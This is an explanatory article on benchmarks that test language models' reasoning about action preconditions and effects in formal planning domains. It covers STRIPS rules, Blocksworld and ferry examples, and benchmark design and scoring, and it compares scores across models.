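# Benchmark evidence on how language models reason about action preconditions

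## Preconditions, effects and how a benchmark tests them

In automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with choosing sequences of actions, a precondition is a fact that must hold before an agent can carry out an action. A robot can lift a box only if its gripper is empty, and a ferry can take a car on board only if both are at the same dock. An effect is a fact that the action makes true or false. Once the robot has lifted the box, its gripper is no longer empty. A plan whose steps each look sensible can therefore fail partway through, because an earlier action made a later action's precondition false.

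Large language models now write plans and often carry them out. To test whether the models handle preconditions and effects correctly, researchers have built benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Their field, reasoning about actions and change, is much older than language models. *ActionReasoningBench* (Handa, Dolin and colleagues, 2024) traces it to work by John McCarthy and others in the early 1960s. *ProRAC* (Wu and Liu, 2025) points out that methods for improving language models at this reasoning are newer and scarcer than the tests.

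The benchmarks cover three basic skills: telling which actions are possible in a given situation, finding the step of a plan whose preconditions fail, and predicting what an action changes. Some benchmarks instead ask a model for a whole plan and check whether it works. But *ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model can reach the goal without planning. A failed plan also gives little indication of which skill the model lacked. On everyday tasks, according to *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), it is hard to tell planning from the retrieval of familiar routines. Designers therefore prefer formal domains, small worlds in which they specify every object, action, precondition and effect, although real actions also have preconditions that no description lists.

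### States, actions and two rules

A formal domain starts from a finite set F of facts. A state s is the subset of F that is true in a situation. Every other fact in F counts as false, so no fact can be unknown.

An action a is defined by three sets of facts: its preconditions pre(a), which must be true before it can be applied; its add effects add(a), which it makes true; and its delete effects del(a), which it makes false.

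- **Applicability:** action a is applicable in state s if pre(a) ⊆ s, that is, if every precondition is among the facts true in s.
- **Progression:** carrying out a in s leads to the state t = (s ∖ del(a)) ∪ add(a). Take s, remove the delete effects, then put in the add effects.

*ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) gives both rules in the STRIPS formalism, which comes from a planning program that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson described in 1971. An action is inapplicable if even one of its preconditions does not hold. In this basic form, preconditions are also always positive, so a designer who wants to require that a hand is not holding anything has to introduce a separate fact, "the hand is empty", and make sure that every action keeps it up to date.

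The progression rule also avoids the frame problem, which early researchers faced when they tried to express in logic what an action leaves unchanged without listing every unchanged fact. Moving a cup, for example, changes the cup's location but not the colour of the walls, the position of the table or many other things. STRIPS needs no such list because any fact that an action neither adds nor deletes stays as it was.

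An ordinary program can apply both rules easily. Finding all applicable actions takes one pass over the list of actions, and progression takes one pass over the facts. The three skills require careful bookkeeping but hardly any search. Finding a plan is much harder. Kokel and colleagues note that it is PSPACE-hard, and most computer scientists believe such problems have no efficient general solution.

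### An example with three blocks

Blocksworld is the standard toy world of the field. It has a table, some blocks and one hand that can hold one block at a time. The version that Valmeekam and colleagues use has four actions, where x and y stand for any two blocks.

| Action | Preconditions | Add effects | Delete effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick-up(x) | clear(x), on-table(x), hand-empty | holding(x) | clear(x), on-table(x), hand-empty |
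| put-down(x) | holding(x) | clear(x), on-table(x), hand-empty | holding(x) |
| stack(x, y) | holding(x), clear(y) | on(x, y), clear(x), hand-empty | holding(x), clear(y) |
| unstack(x, y) | on(x, y), clear(x), hand-empty | holding(x), clear(y) | on(x, y), clear(x), hand-empty |

A block is clear when nothing is on top of it and the hand is not holding it. Suppose that block A sits on block B, that B and a third block C stand on the table, and that the hand is empty. The state is then

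s = {on(A, B), on-table(B), on-table(C), clear(A), clear(C), hand-empty}.

Replacing x and y with actual blocks gives 18 concrete actions: three ways to pick up, three to put down, six to stack and six to unstack. Only two of them are applicable in s. One is unstack(A, B), whose preconditions on(A, B), clear(A) and hand-empty are all in s. The other is pick-up(C), whose preconditions clear(C), on-table(C) and hand-empty are also all in s.

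The other 16 actions each have at least one unmet precondition. Every put-down and stack action requires the hand to be holding a block, but the hand is empty. The other five unstack actions each require a block to be on another block that it is not on. pick-up(A) is not applicable because A is not on the table. pick-up(B) has three preconditions, and two of them, on-table(B) and hand-empty, hold. The third, clear(B), is not in s because A is on top of B, so the action is not applicable.

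Now carry out unstack(A, B). Removing its delete effects on(A, B), clear(A) and hand-empty from s leaves on-table(B), on-table(C) and clear(C). Putting in its add effects holding(A) and clear(B) completes the new state:

t = {on-table(B), on-table(C), clear(B), clear(C), holding(A)}.

Block B is now clear, but pick-up(B) is still not applicable because the action that cleared B also filled the hand. A solver that checks only the precondition that was missing before will wrongly conclude that it can pick up B. The action also made clear(A) false, even though nothing is on top of A, because the domain's definition of "clear" differs from the everyday meaning.

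### Executable plans, valid plans and validators

A plan is a sequence of actions. It is executable from a given state if each action is applicable in the state that the previous actions produce. It is valid if it is executable and the goal holds in the final state. Attempting an action that is not applicable is a precondition violation.

Let the goal in the example be on(B, C), with s as the starting state:

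- unstack(A, B), put-down(A), pick-up(B), stack(B, C) is a valid plan.
- unstack(A, B), stack(A, C) is executable, but it leaves A on C and B on the table, so it is not valid.
- unstack(A, B), pick-up(B), stack(B, C) breaks at step 2, where the hand is still holding A.

Researchers write such domains in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which dates from 1998 and has STRIPS at its core. A domain file contains the action templates, and a problem file contains the objects, the initial state and the goal. In PDDL, picking up a block looks like this:

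```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (clear ?x) (on-table ?x) (hand-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x)
               (not (clear ?x)) (not (on-table ?x)) (not (hand-empty))))
```

The facts marked "not" under ":effect" are the delete effects.

A validator is a program that checks a plan step by step against a PDDL domain and problem. The best known is VAL, built for the third International Planning Competition, where it checked several thousand plans. Howey, Long and Fox (2004), in *VAL*, define executable and valid plans much as above, with additions for actions that take time or change quantities continuously.

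With no options set, VAL reports only that a plan has failed. Its verbose output also identifies the actions that failed. An advice facility lists which facts would have to become true or false to satisfy each unsatisfied precondition; for the broken plan above, that would be hand-empty at step 2. Howey and colleagues added this facility because a long precondition can fail on a single point, and they give the example of a factory machine that nobody has switched on. The advice does not propose an action to fix the failure, since in the worst case that would mean planning all over again.

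### From a formal domain to a set of questions

A formal domain lets a benchmark's makers generate questions in bulk and compute the answers. They begin with PDDL domains, many from the International Planning Competition, create problems of various sizes, and then collect states from those problems. For ACPBench, Kokel and colleagues took 25 problems per domain and used planning software to produce about 1,000 plans for each. They gathered the states along those plans and took random walks from them for variety. For ActionReasoningBench, Handa and colleagues used ten problems per domain, with the planner Fast Downward to find plans and VAL to check them. They translated the result into answer set programming, a form of logic programming, and used a solver to list the true facts and the possible and impossible actions for every state along the plans.

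The answers follow from the two rules. For a yes/no question on applicability, the program picks an applicable action when the answer should be "yes" and an inapplicable one when it should be "no". State s in the example has two applicable actions and 16 inapplicable ones to choose from. A multiple-choice question combines one applicable action with three inapplicable ones.

For progression, ACPBench sorts all facts into four groups according to whether they are true before and after the action. For unstack(A, B), on-table(C) stays true, on(A, B) becomes false, clear(B) becomes true, and on(C, A) stays false. Because the questions draw on every group, a model cannot do well just by repeating the old state or by naming only what appears in the action.

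Questions about broken plans take more work to construct. For ACPBench, the program starts from the end of a plan, swaps in an inapplicable action, and cuts the sequence off right after it, so the break is always at the last step. For ACPBench Hard, Kokel and colleagues replace a randomly chosen action, keep the steps that follow, and ask for the position of the first inapplicable action. In one example, a ferry with room for one car boards car c2, sails to the other dock, and is then supposed to board c2 again. The second boarding is the fifth action, but the stored answer is 4 because the answer key counts from zero. The stored question doesn't mention this convention, so a model has to infer it from the instructions or the two worked examples in the prompt.

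PlanBench requires the model to judge whether a plan is valid and, if some step is inapplicable, to identify the first such step and at least one of its missing preconditions. In one sample, the hand has just unstacked a yellow block and step 2 is to pick up the same block, but none of that step's three preconditions is met.

Researchers then translate the problems into English. Valmeekam and colleagues wrote a sentence template for each kind of fact and each action. The ACPBench team first tried to have language models write the templates, but found the results unreliable and had five researchers write them instead. Handa and colleagues used templates with up to three wordings for each item, then had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct paraphrase the text so that long action sequences would sound less repetitive. Three annotators reviewed the templated and paraphrased versions for naturalness. Translation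 makes a computed answer somewhat less certain, because the software proves it correct for the PDDL version, and the proof applies to the English question only if the wording is faithful.

The English versions also differ in how much they spell out. A PlanBench prompt gives all the rules of the domain, including that the hand must be empty before it can pick up a block. The ferry description in ACPBench mentions the limit of one car and names the actions, but a reader has to work out that the ferry must be at the dock where the car is waiting. ACPBench therefore partly measures whether a model can fill in an obvious precondition. Kokel and colleagues also tried prompts containing the PDDL files, which state the preconditions explicitly, with one model, DeepSeek V3.

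Familiar names can also help a model because it may have seen many Blocksworld plans in training. PlanBench therefore includes obfuscated versions, which replace the meaningful names with misleading words or random strings but keep the structure, so the problem is the same for a conventional planner. In its Mystery Blocksworld, "pick up" becomes "attack", a clear block is a "province", and an empty hand is "harmony".

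The last choice is the form of the answer, which determines how it is graded. Yes/no and four-option multiple-choice answers only need to be compared with a stored key, but blind guessing is right half or a quarter of the time. Guessing almost never works on open questions. They are also closer to real planning, because a planner isn't given four actions to choose from.

ACPBench Hard contains only open-ended questions, and most of its scoring is all or nothing. A model gets no credit if it lists only nine of ten applicable actions, or if it lists all ten and adds one that is not applicable. This scoring is harsher in domains with more applicable actions. In 11 of the 13 domains, no question has more than ten, but in Alfworld, a simulated household, the average is 66 and the maximum is 99.

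### Five benchmarks compared

Weinan He and three colleagues published the fifth benchmark, TRAC (Textual Reasoning about Actions and Change), in 2023. According to Handa and colleagues, its action sequences have at most three steps and its problems at most five objects, compared with 48 steps and 24 objects in PlanBench.

| Benchmark | Domains | Questions | Applicable actions | Failing step | Progression | Answer format | Grader |
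|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanBench (2022) | 2, plus obfuscated versions | about 26,250 | Not separately | Yes, with a missing precondition | Yes | Open | Validator and plan executor |
| TRAC (2023) | 1 | about 15,000 | Yes | Only whether a sequence is executable | Yes | Yes/no | String match |
| ActionReasoningBench (2024) | 8 | 3,498 for testing, about 152,000 in all | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes/no and open | String match for yes/no, a language model for open answers, humans for one subset |
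| ACPBench (2024) | 13 | about 1,800 for testing | Yes | Only whether a sequence is executable | Yes | Yes/no and multiple choice | String match |
| ACPBench Hard (2025, revised 2026) | 13 | 1,040 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Open | Purpose-built validators |

The ACPBench total is calculated from the benchmark's page, where IBM lists ten yes/no and ten multiple-choice questions for each domain and task. Both ACPBench collections also cover more than the three skills, with questions on whether a fact or an action could ever become possible, which steps of a plan are unnecessary, and which facts must be true at some point in every valid plan. ACPBench Hard adds questions on choosing a next action that brings the goal closer. Some of these tasks have no complete answer key, so the grading program has to run a planner on the model's answer.

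Scores from different rows of the table are not comparable, even where the skill has the same name. ActionReasoningBench's "action executability" category combines two skills in one score: finding the first impossible action in a sequence, and listing all possible actions in the state that a sequence leads to. For the listing question, a model must work out the state after 1, 10 or 19 actions before it can judge which actions are applicable, whereas ACPBench describes the current state in the question. Kokel and colleagues object that such composite questions make it hard to locate the source of an error. That is true, though an agent in the middle of a task also has to both track the state and judge which actions are possible.

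They also consider a language model an unreliable grader of open answers. Handa and colleagues used one because exact matching fails on free text and human grading does not scale. They kept human graders for questions on ramifications, the indirect effects that follow from general rules instead of an action's own list. The objection has some merit here, because their grader, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, was also one of the models under test and had paraphrased the questions. ACPBench Hard instead extracts the model's answer with a small grammar that skips stray words, then checks the answer by computation.

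### Ordinary and reasoning models

The models tested fall into two groups. An ordinary language model starts answering immediately unless the prompt tells it to think step by step, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. A reasoning model is trained to produce a long chain of intermediate reasoning before it answers, even without such a prompt. The first widely known reasoning model was OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024. Later examples include DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT OSS models.

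The extra reasoning takes more time and money. On the multiple-choice questions in ACPBench, o1-preview generated an average of 5,705 tokens (word fragments) per question, while Kokel and colleagues limited the ordinary models to 1,024. They reported that evaluating o1 cost roughly 20 times as much as evaluating GPT-4o, and warned that the comparison was not even-handed. In ACPBench Hard, the team set the limit at 1,000 tokens but raised it to 4,000 for the GPT OSS models because their chains of reasoning were longer. A reasoning model may fail a question simply because it reaches the limit before giving its answer.

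## Telling which actions are possible in a given state

Benchmarks use three forms of question to test whether a model can recognise applicable actions. In the easiest, the model judges whether one named action is applicable. In a harder form, it picks the applicable action from four options. In the hardest, it must list every applicable action without being given candidates.

All eight 2024 models in the table scored far lower when they had to list every possible action than when they answered yes/no or four-choice questions. GPT-4o, for example, got 97% of the yes/no questions, 89% of the four-choice questions and 25% of the lists right. o1-preview, however, did slightly better on four-choice questions than on yes/no questions. The first two columns of scores come from ACPBench, where Kokel and colleagues gave the models two worked examples and asked them to think step by step. The last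 column comes from ACPBench Hard. Each score is based on 130 questions.

| Model (2024) | Yes/no | One of four | Full list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 57% | 0% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 81% | 38% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 84% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 95% | 87% | 14% |
| GPT-4o mini | 91% | 74% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 89% | 25% |
| o1-mini | 91% | 77% | 38% |
| o1-preview | 93% | 95% | 44% |
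| Blind guessing | 50% | 25% | close to 0% |

### One action, yes or no

In ACPBench's Swap domain, eight people each hold one item and can trade with one another. To trade, both people must hold the items they are giving away. Zoe has a guitar and Dave has ice skates, so Zoe can trade the guitar for Dave's ice skates.

By late 2024, the larger non-reasoning models rarely got these questions wrong. Small models did little better than chance, with Mistral 7B scoring 62% and Granite-code 8B scoring 59%. The reasoning models did no better than the larger non-reasoning ones. o1-preview scored slightly below GPT-4o, but the gap was only five questions out of 130.

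The prompt affected scores more than the choice among the leading models did. Without worked examples or the request to think step by step, GPT-4o's score fell from 97% to 68%, while o1-preview's fell only from 93% to 88%. The worked examples include preconditions that the English descriptions omit, such as that the ferry must be at dock l1 to sail from it. GPT-4o may therefore have needed the examples to identify which preconditions to check.

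### One action out of four

The four-choice form is slightly older. In *What's the Plan?*, Hirsch, Uziel and Anaby-Tavor (2024) gave seven models a state and four actions to choose from in each of five domains. The January 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo did best, averaging 71%. Llama 3 70B scored 57%, and Falcon 180B scored 21%, which is below chance.

Scores vary widely between domains. GPT-4 Turbo scored 84% or more in Ferry, Grippers and Depots but only 38% in Minigrid, where some goals cannot be achieved until others have been. Hirsch and colleagues included both Ferry and Grippers because the two are very similar, so a model that checks preconditions should do about equally well in both. GPT-4 Turbo did, with 84% in Ferry and 86% in Grippers, but Mistral 7B scored 66% in Ferry and 30% in Grippers, which suggests that it was responding to the familiar story more than to the rules.

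On ACPBench's four-choice questions, GPT-4o scored 89%, about what its yes/no score would predict. Four options require four checks, and a model that gets each check right 97% of the time gets all four right 88% of the time. The same calculation predicts 75% for o1-preview, but it scored 95%. Kokel and colleagues noticed that the o1 models went through the options one by one before choosing. Since exactly one option is correct, a model that finds two applicable actions, or none, can detect its mistake and check again.

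Training on similar questions also helps a great deal. Kokel and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Granite-code 8B, on questions from eight of the 13 domains. Its score on four-choice applicability questions rose from 15% to 92% in those domains and from 14% to 62% in the other five, where the best general model scored 88%.

Some remaining errors seem to come from complicated domains. Wu and Liu (2025) found that GPT-4o scored at least 80% on four-choice questions in five of six domains but 40% in Rovers, which has nine kinds of action and 25 kinds of fact. Their method, ProRAC, combines a language model with a symbolic procedure and raised GPT-4o's Rovers score to 90%. With GPT-4o mini, it lowered the score from 70% to 60%. ACPBench has only ten such questions per domain, so that drop amounts to one question.

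### Open answers after a series of actions

On the open questions in ActionReasoningBench's executability category, Handa and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 27% after one action, 34% after ten and 42% after nineteen. Llama 3.1 70B scored 33%, 41% and 30% after the same numbers of actions.

GPT-4o's apparent improvement on longer sequences could easily be chance, because each score is based on fewer than 50 questions and has a standard error of about seven points. It would also be odd if longer sequences made the task easier. The category combines two tasks, finding the first inapplicable action and listing all applicable ones, so the scores don't measure how well GPT-4o does at either one alone.

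Fine-tuning also raised Llama 3.1 8B's scores in this category, from 8% to 31%, 11% to 48% and 8% to 38% for the three lengths, about level with GPT-4o. Handa and colleagues did not run o1-preview on this category because of its cost.

### Every applicable action

One ACPBench Hard question describes a ferry at dock l0 with car c2 on board. With 20 cars and two docks, there are 82 actions in total: 40 ways to board a car, 40 ways to unload one, and two crossings. The only two applicable actions are unloading c2 at l0 and sailing to l1. Finding them doesn't require checking all 82 separately, because the ferry is full, which rules out every boarding, and c2 is the only car that can be unloaded.

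Language models did badly on these questions. None of the four small and medium-sized models that Kokel and colleagues tested scored above 2%. Among the larger ordinary models, GPT-4o led with 25%, followed by DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) with 21%. The reasoning models were spread across the whole range:

- o1-preview (2024): 44%
- o1-mini (2024): 38%
- DeepSeek R1 (January 2025): 5%
- GPT OSS 20B (August 2025): 3%
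- GPT OSS 120B (August 2025): 0%

Vague English descriptions explain some of the errors. When Kokel and colleagues gave DeepSeek V3 the PDDL files, which state every precondition, its score rose from 21% to 31%. With both the files and the English text it reached 32%, so about two-thirds of its lists were still wrong.

The gap between question formats has also persisted in newer models. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families, most of them small, in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*. On average, the models correctly answered about 82% of yes/no applicability questions, 79% of four-choice questions and 16% of questions that asked for a list.

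### What exact-set scoring measures

Because ACPBench Hard gives credit only for an exact list, small error rates turn into large ones. Suppose there are n candidate actions and a model judges each one correctly with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of a perfect list is then

P = pⁿ.

With 40 candidate actions, a model that is 98% accurate on each one produces a perfect list about 45% of the time, and a model that is 95% accurate does so about 13% of the time. To get nine lists in ten right, a model would need to be about 99.7% accurate on each candidate. A model can therefore understand individual preconditions well and still get a low list score.

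The formula is only a rough guide because a model's judgements are not independent. In the ferry example, a model gets 40 answers right at once if it notices that the ferry is full, and may get many wrong if it doesn't. With n = 40 and GPT-4o's yes/no accuracy, the formula predicts 29% perfect lists. GPT-4o scored 25%, but the match is partly luck because the number of candidates varies widely between questions. For o1-preview, the formula predicts 6%, far below the actual 44%.

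Partial credit gives a fuller picture. The Jaccard score divides the number of actions that appear in both the model's list and the correct list by the number that appear in either. A list with nine of ten correct actions and no wrong ones scores 0.9 instead of zero. On this measure Mixtral 8x22B rises from 10% to 38% and o1-preview from 44% to 57%. The breakdown for o1-preview shows where it went wrong:

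| Domain | Applicable actions (average) | Exact list | Jaccard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitall | 2.8 | 90% | 90% |
| Goldminer | 2.8 | 90% | 90% |
| Grid | 4.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Blocksworld | 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Ferry | 5.0 | 50% | 50% |
| Grippers | 6.1 | 0% | 0% |
| Rovers | 7.9 | 20% | 57% |
| Satellite | 8.0 | 20% | 29% |
| Floortile | 9.5 | 20% | 73% |
| Logistics | 9.5 | 20% | 20% |
| Depot | 9.7 | 30% | 54% |
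| Swap | 37.8 | 30% | 63% |
| Alfworld | 66.2 | 0% | 20% |

o1-preview was nearly perfect in the four domains with the shortest lists and got at most half the lists right everywhere else. Length is not the only factor, however. Swap has long lists but a single simple kind of action, and o1-preview did better there than in Rovers or Satellite. In Floortile most of its wrong lists were near misses.

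The zero in Grippers looks suspicious because o1-preview also did poorly there on a different task, choosing a next action that brings the goal closer. On that task, it scored only 10% in Grippers but at least 80% in each of the other 12 domains. Picking at random among the applicable actions would have scored 20% in Grippers, and no other large model that Kokel and colleagues compared scored above 30% there. These results suggest a problem with how the benchmark words or grades Grippers questions, though this is an inference.

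Whether exact-set scoring is fair depends on how the list of actions will be used. Kokel and colleagues want to know whether a language model could supply actions to a conventional planner. If the model omits an action, the planner may miss the only route to the goal. If it invents one, the planner may produce a plan that can't be carried out, which they consider arguably worse. But an agent carrying out a task needs only one good action at a time. On the next-action task, where a correct answer must be both applicable and useful, GPT-4o scored 55%, GPT OSS 120B 78% and o1-preview 80%.

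These results show that Kokel and colleagues go too far when they write in the abstract that the models lack even the basic ability to identify which actions are possible in a state. The list scores show that the models could not reliably list every possible action, but a model that usually picks a useful, applicable action can clearly identify some of them.

### Did the reasoning models run out of room?

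A lack of ability does not easily explain the low list scores of DeepSeek R1 and the GPT OSS models. R1 scored 5% on lists, while DeepSeek V3, the ordinary model it is built on, scored 21%. GPT OSS 120B got no lists right but chose a correct next action 78% of the time.

A likely explanation is that the models ran out of tokens. The limit was 1,000 tokens, or 4,000 for the GPT OSS models. With no limit, o1-preview had used more than 5,000 on ACPBench's easier four-choice questions. A model that writes out a check for each of dozens of actions could easily reach the limit before it gives its final list. The published settings also stop the output at a blank line, and chains of reasoning often contain blank lines.

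Kokel and colleagues did not test this explanation, so it remains an inference. They report few problems in extracting answers, but their extraction program skips ordinary words and keeps anything that looks like an action, so it could have built a wrong list from unfinished reasoning without registering an error. R1's 77% score on predicting the effects of an action is some evidence against the explanation, because the same 1,000-token limit applied and cannot have cut off all its answers. But that task involves only one action and probably needs less reasoning.

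For their 2026 results, Huang and colleagues allowed Qwen3.5-27B up to 32,768 tokens and Gemma 4 12B up to 16,384, then used a separate step to extract the final answer from the reasoning. Qwen got 39% of the lists right and Gemma 35%. Both models are much smaller than GPT OSS 120B, so its score of zero is very probably due to the test conditions. But the models and prompts also differed, so isolating the effect of length would require rerunning the same model with different limits.

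Even with more room, both models still got more than 60% of the lists wrong. In another version of the test, Huang and colleagues ran the models as agents that could keep notes in files. Most of the agents' failures they examined were genuine mistakes, including incomplete lists of applicable actions.

The models also had to write a Python program to work out the answer. Their scores on lists fell, to 28% for Qwen and 7% for Gemma. Across all tasks, Gemma used its entire 32,768-token allowance in 51% of its attempts to write a program, so output limits still affect some results in 2026. A loop in which the model analysed its failures and tried again raised both models' scores to about 47%.

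Huang and colleagues left out proprietary models such as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% of the problems in four PlanBench sets. Every step of a valid plan must be applicable, so this is indirect evidence that recent proprietary models are good at choosing applicable actions. But a model can find a valid plan without listing every applicable action, so the result does not show how well such models would do at listing them all.

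### Actions that can never become applicable

Action reachability depends on which states the agent can reach from the current one. In ACPBench Hard, the model must name an action that can never become applicable, whatever the agent does first, or answer "None" if there is no such action.

In Blocksworld, for example, if the notation allows a block to be stacked on itself, the action stack(A, A) requires both holding(A) and clear(A). Each can be true at some point, but picking up or unstacking A makes holding(A) true and clear(A) false in the same step. The two preconditions are therefore never true together, so stack(A, A) is never applicable.

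A solver can show that an action is reachable by finding one sequence of steps that leads to it, but to show that the action is unreachable, it has to rule out every sequence. Like planning, the problem is PSPACE-hard in general, although many cases have a short explanation like the one above.

When ACPBench supplied candidate actions, o1-preview had a clear lead, scoring 72.5% on yes/no questions and 85% on four-choice questions, against 57.5% and 52.5% for GPT-4o. The smaller o1-mini scored 70% on four-choice questions but only 56% on yes/no questions, slightly below GPT-4o. Without them, every model in ACPBench Hard did badly. GPT OSS 120B scored 13%, o1-preview 12% and GPT OSS 20B 9%. The best non-reasoning model, DeepSeek V3, scored 5%, and GPT-4o scored 1%.

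Even the correct answers show little sign of searching through possible states. Of o1-preview's 16 correct answers, nine were "None" and four said that a block cannot be stacked on or unstacked from itself. Five of DeepSeek V3's six correct answers and four of Llama 3.1 405B's five also said this about blocks. All eight of o1-mini's correct answers were "None".

The model o1-preview correctly answered "None" nine times, so at least nine of the 130 questions have that answer. A program that always printed "None" would score at least 7%, more than any ordinary model in the test. In 2026, Qwen3.5-27B scored 7% and Gemma 4 12B scored 8%, hardly better than that minimum.

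Huang and colleagues describe a failure in a logistics problem where an aeroplane can fly only between airports, so it can never unload a package anywhere else. The model instead answered that a flight between two airports was impossible, although that flight was already applicable in the starting state. The model had guessed which locations were airports from where the aeroplane stood, and it never followed up its own note to check for others.

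They argue that such failures reflect a separate ability. Using a method from educational testing, they modelled the probability that a model answers a question correctly as

P = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are a model's two abilities, and b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulties on the matching scales. Huang and colleagues interpret the first ability as checking actions and their immediate effects, and the second as working out what is possible across many states. Because the formula multiplies the two parts, strength in one cannot make up for weakness in the other. For example, if θ₂ is 3.6 points below b₂, the model has at most about a 3% chance of success, however good it is at checking single actions.

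Listing applicable actions was the hardest task on the first scale and fairly hard on the second, where action reachability was by far the hardest. Larger models were much stronger in the first ability but barely stronger in the second. This is weak evidence that the second ability does not improve with size, because nearly every model scored close to zero on action reachability and the largest had only 27 billion parameters.

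Huang and colleagues also tested the models with a hint, a computed list of every reachable action, shortened to a summary when it was too long. A model then only had to name an action missing from the list, but Qwen's score rose from 7% to just 10%, and Gemma's from 8% to 9%. The list should have helped much more if the main difficulty were exploring the possible states. The models may have had trouble finding what was absent from a long list, or they may have given answers in a form that the grader did not accept.

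## Finding the step whose preconditions fail

A model that can judge one action in a state it has been told about may still miss a broken plan. The question describes only the starting state, so the model has to work out every later state itself. In the ferry question from ACPBench Hard, for example, the ferry starts empty at dock l0, where car c2 is waiting, and the sequence begins like this:

| Step | Action | Ferry afterwards | Car c2 afterwards |
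|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Board c2 at l0 | At l0, full | On board |
| 2 | Unload c2 at l0 | At l0, empty | At l0 |
| 3 | Board c2 at l0 | At l0, full | On board |
| 4 | Sail from l0 to l1 | At l1, full | On board |
| 5 | Board c2 at l1 | Not applicable | |

Step 5 requires the ferry to be at l1 and empty, and c2 to be waiting at l1. The ferry is at l1, but it is not empty and c2 is not waiting there. The ferry started empty, and each of the first three steps changed whether it was empty, so a model that misses one change will be wrong about whether the ferry has room.

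The generator replaced one step of a valid plan with this boarding. The original step was almost certainly the unloading of c2 at l1, where the goal requires it to be. Without the unloading, the ferry stays full, so step 6, which boards another car, fails too. One replacement can therefore break several steps, and the model has to find the first one that fails.

### Counting instead of tracking

In many domains, a solver can check a step without rebuilding every state. Suppose that every effect really changes something, so that no action adds a fact that is already true or deletes one that is already false. Then, as long as no earlier step has failed, the truth of a fact f just before step i is

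n(f, i) = (1 if f is true at the start, otherwise 0) + (earlier steps that add f) − (earlier steps that delete f).

The result is 1 if f is true and 0 if f is false. For "the ferry is empty" before step 5, the result is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0.

Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) used this shortcut in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* to study transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. Transformers are good at counting items in their input. The researchers proved that, under an idealised model of training, transformers can learn from short plans in such domains to check longer plans, even ones with more objects.

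The shortcut fails when effects can be redundant. If a plan puts red balls into a bag twice and then removes all the red balls, the count is 2 − 1 = 1, but no red ball is left. The solver has to find the last action that affected the fact instead. Sarrof and colleagues proved that for some STRIPS domains of this kind, transformers should not be expected to generalise to longer plans.

To test the theory, the researchers trained small transformers on plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested them on plans of 101 to 200. Accuracy stayed high when every effect changed something, but fell as plans got longer in the version of the bag domain that allowed redundant actions. In Lights Out, a puzzle where pressing a light switches it and its neighbours, accuracy was no better than chance when the effects depended on which lights were already on. It was perfect when the researchers rewrote the puzzle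 with a separate action for each combination of lights.

These small models gave a verdict without writing anything down first, so their limits may not apply to a model that writes out the state after each step. Many standard planning domains also meet the condition for counting, so models could in principle handle long plans in them.

### Choosing a verdict

ACPBench asks for a verdict on the whole sequence, with four options:

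- One step is not an action in the domain at all.
- Every step is a real action, but one is inapplicable.
- Every step is applicable, but the sequence does not reach the goal.
- The sequence is a valid plan.

The generator creates a sequence that misses the goal by replacing the end of a valid plan with random applicable actions. It creates a step that is not a real action by garbling the wording of one step. ACPBench also has yes/no questions about the same distinctions. In ACPBench Hard, the model must give the position of the first inapplicable action. The table compares the three formats. Each prompt includes two worked examples, and each score is based on 130 questions.

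| Model (2024) | Yes/no | Four options | Position of first failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% | 38% | 13% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 38% | 17% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66% | 47% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 77% | 63% | 48% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 46% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 54% | 62% |
| o1-mini | 82% | 56% | 78% |
| o1-preview | 90% | 63% | 26% |

Finding the failing step was the hardest of the seven ACPBench tasks in four-option form for o1-preview, and nearly the hardest for GPT-4o. Kokel and colleagues give GPT-4o's score as 52.5% in their introduction, but their results tables list 53.8% for this task and 52.5% for action reachability.

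The benchmark's wording may partly explain the gap between o1-preview's 90% and 63%. The benchmark calls a sequence "not valid" if it contains a step that is not a real action, and "valid, but not applicable" if a real action's preconditions fail. In ordinary English, a plan with an impossible step is also not valid, so a model could find the step that fails and still choose the wrong label. The worked examples did not help o1-preview with this distinction, since it scored 71% without them, but GPT-4o fell to 38% without them.

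Fine-tuning raised Granite-code 8B's four-option score from 39% to 88% in the eight training domains, where the best general model scored 58%. The gain was smaller in the five other domains, where its score rose from 26% to 54%, still below the best general model's 71%.

### Naming the position

GPT-4o did better at answering an open question about which step fails than at choosing among four verdicts on the sequence, although open questions are usually much harder. Kokel and colleagues found that this was the only task where the open format did not clearly increase GPT-4o's error rate. This is probably because the open question reveals that some step is inapplicable, so the model doesn't have to check the goal or decide what kind of fault the sequence has.

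Among the other models, GPT OSS 120B (August 2025) scored 70% on the open question, DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) 56%, DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) 53% and GPT OSS 20B (August 2025) 14%. The four small and medium-sized models scored between 9% and 15%.

Spelling out the preconditions made little difference. DeepSeek V3 scored 55% with the PDDL files instead of the English description, and 61% with both. The same files raised its score by ten points on the task of listing applicable actions. This suggests that its main difficulty here was following the plan or reporting the failing step's position, rather than working out the preconditions that the English description left unstated.

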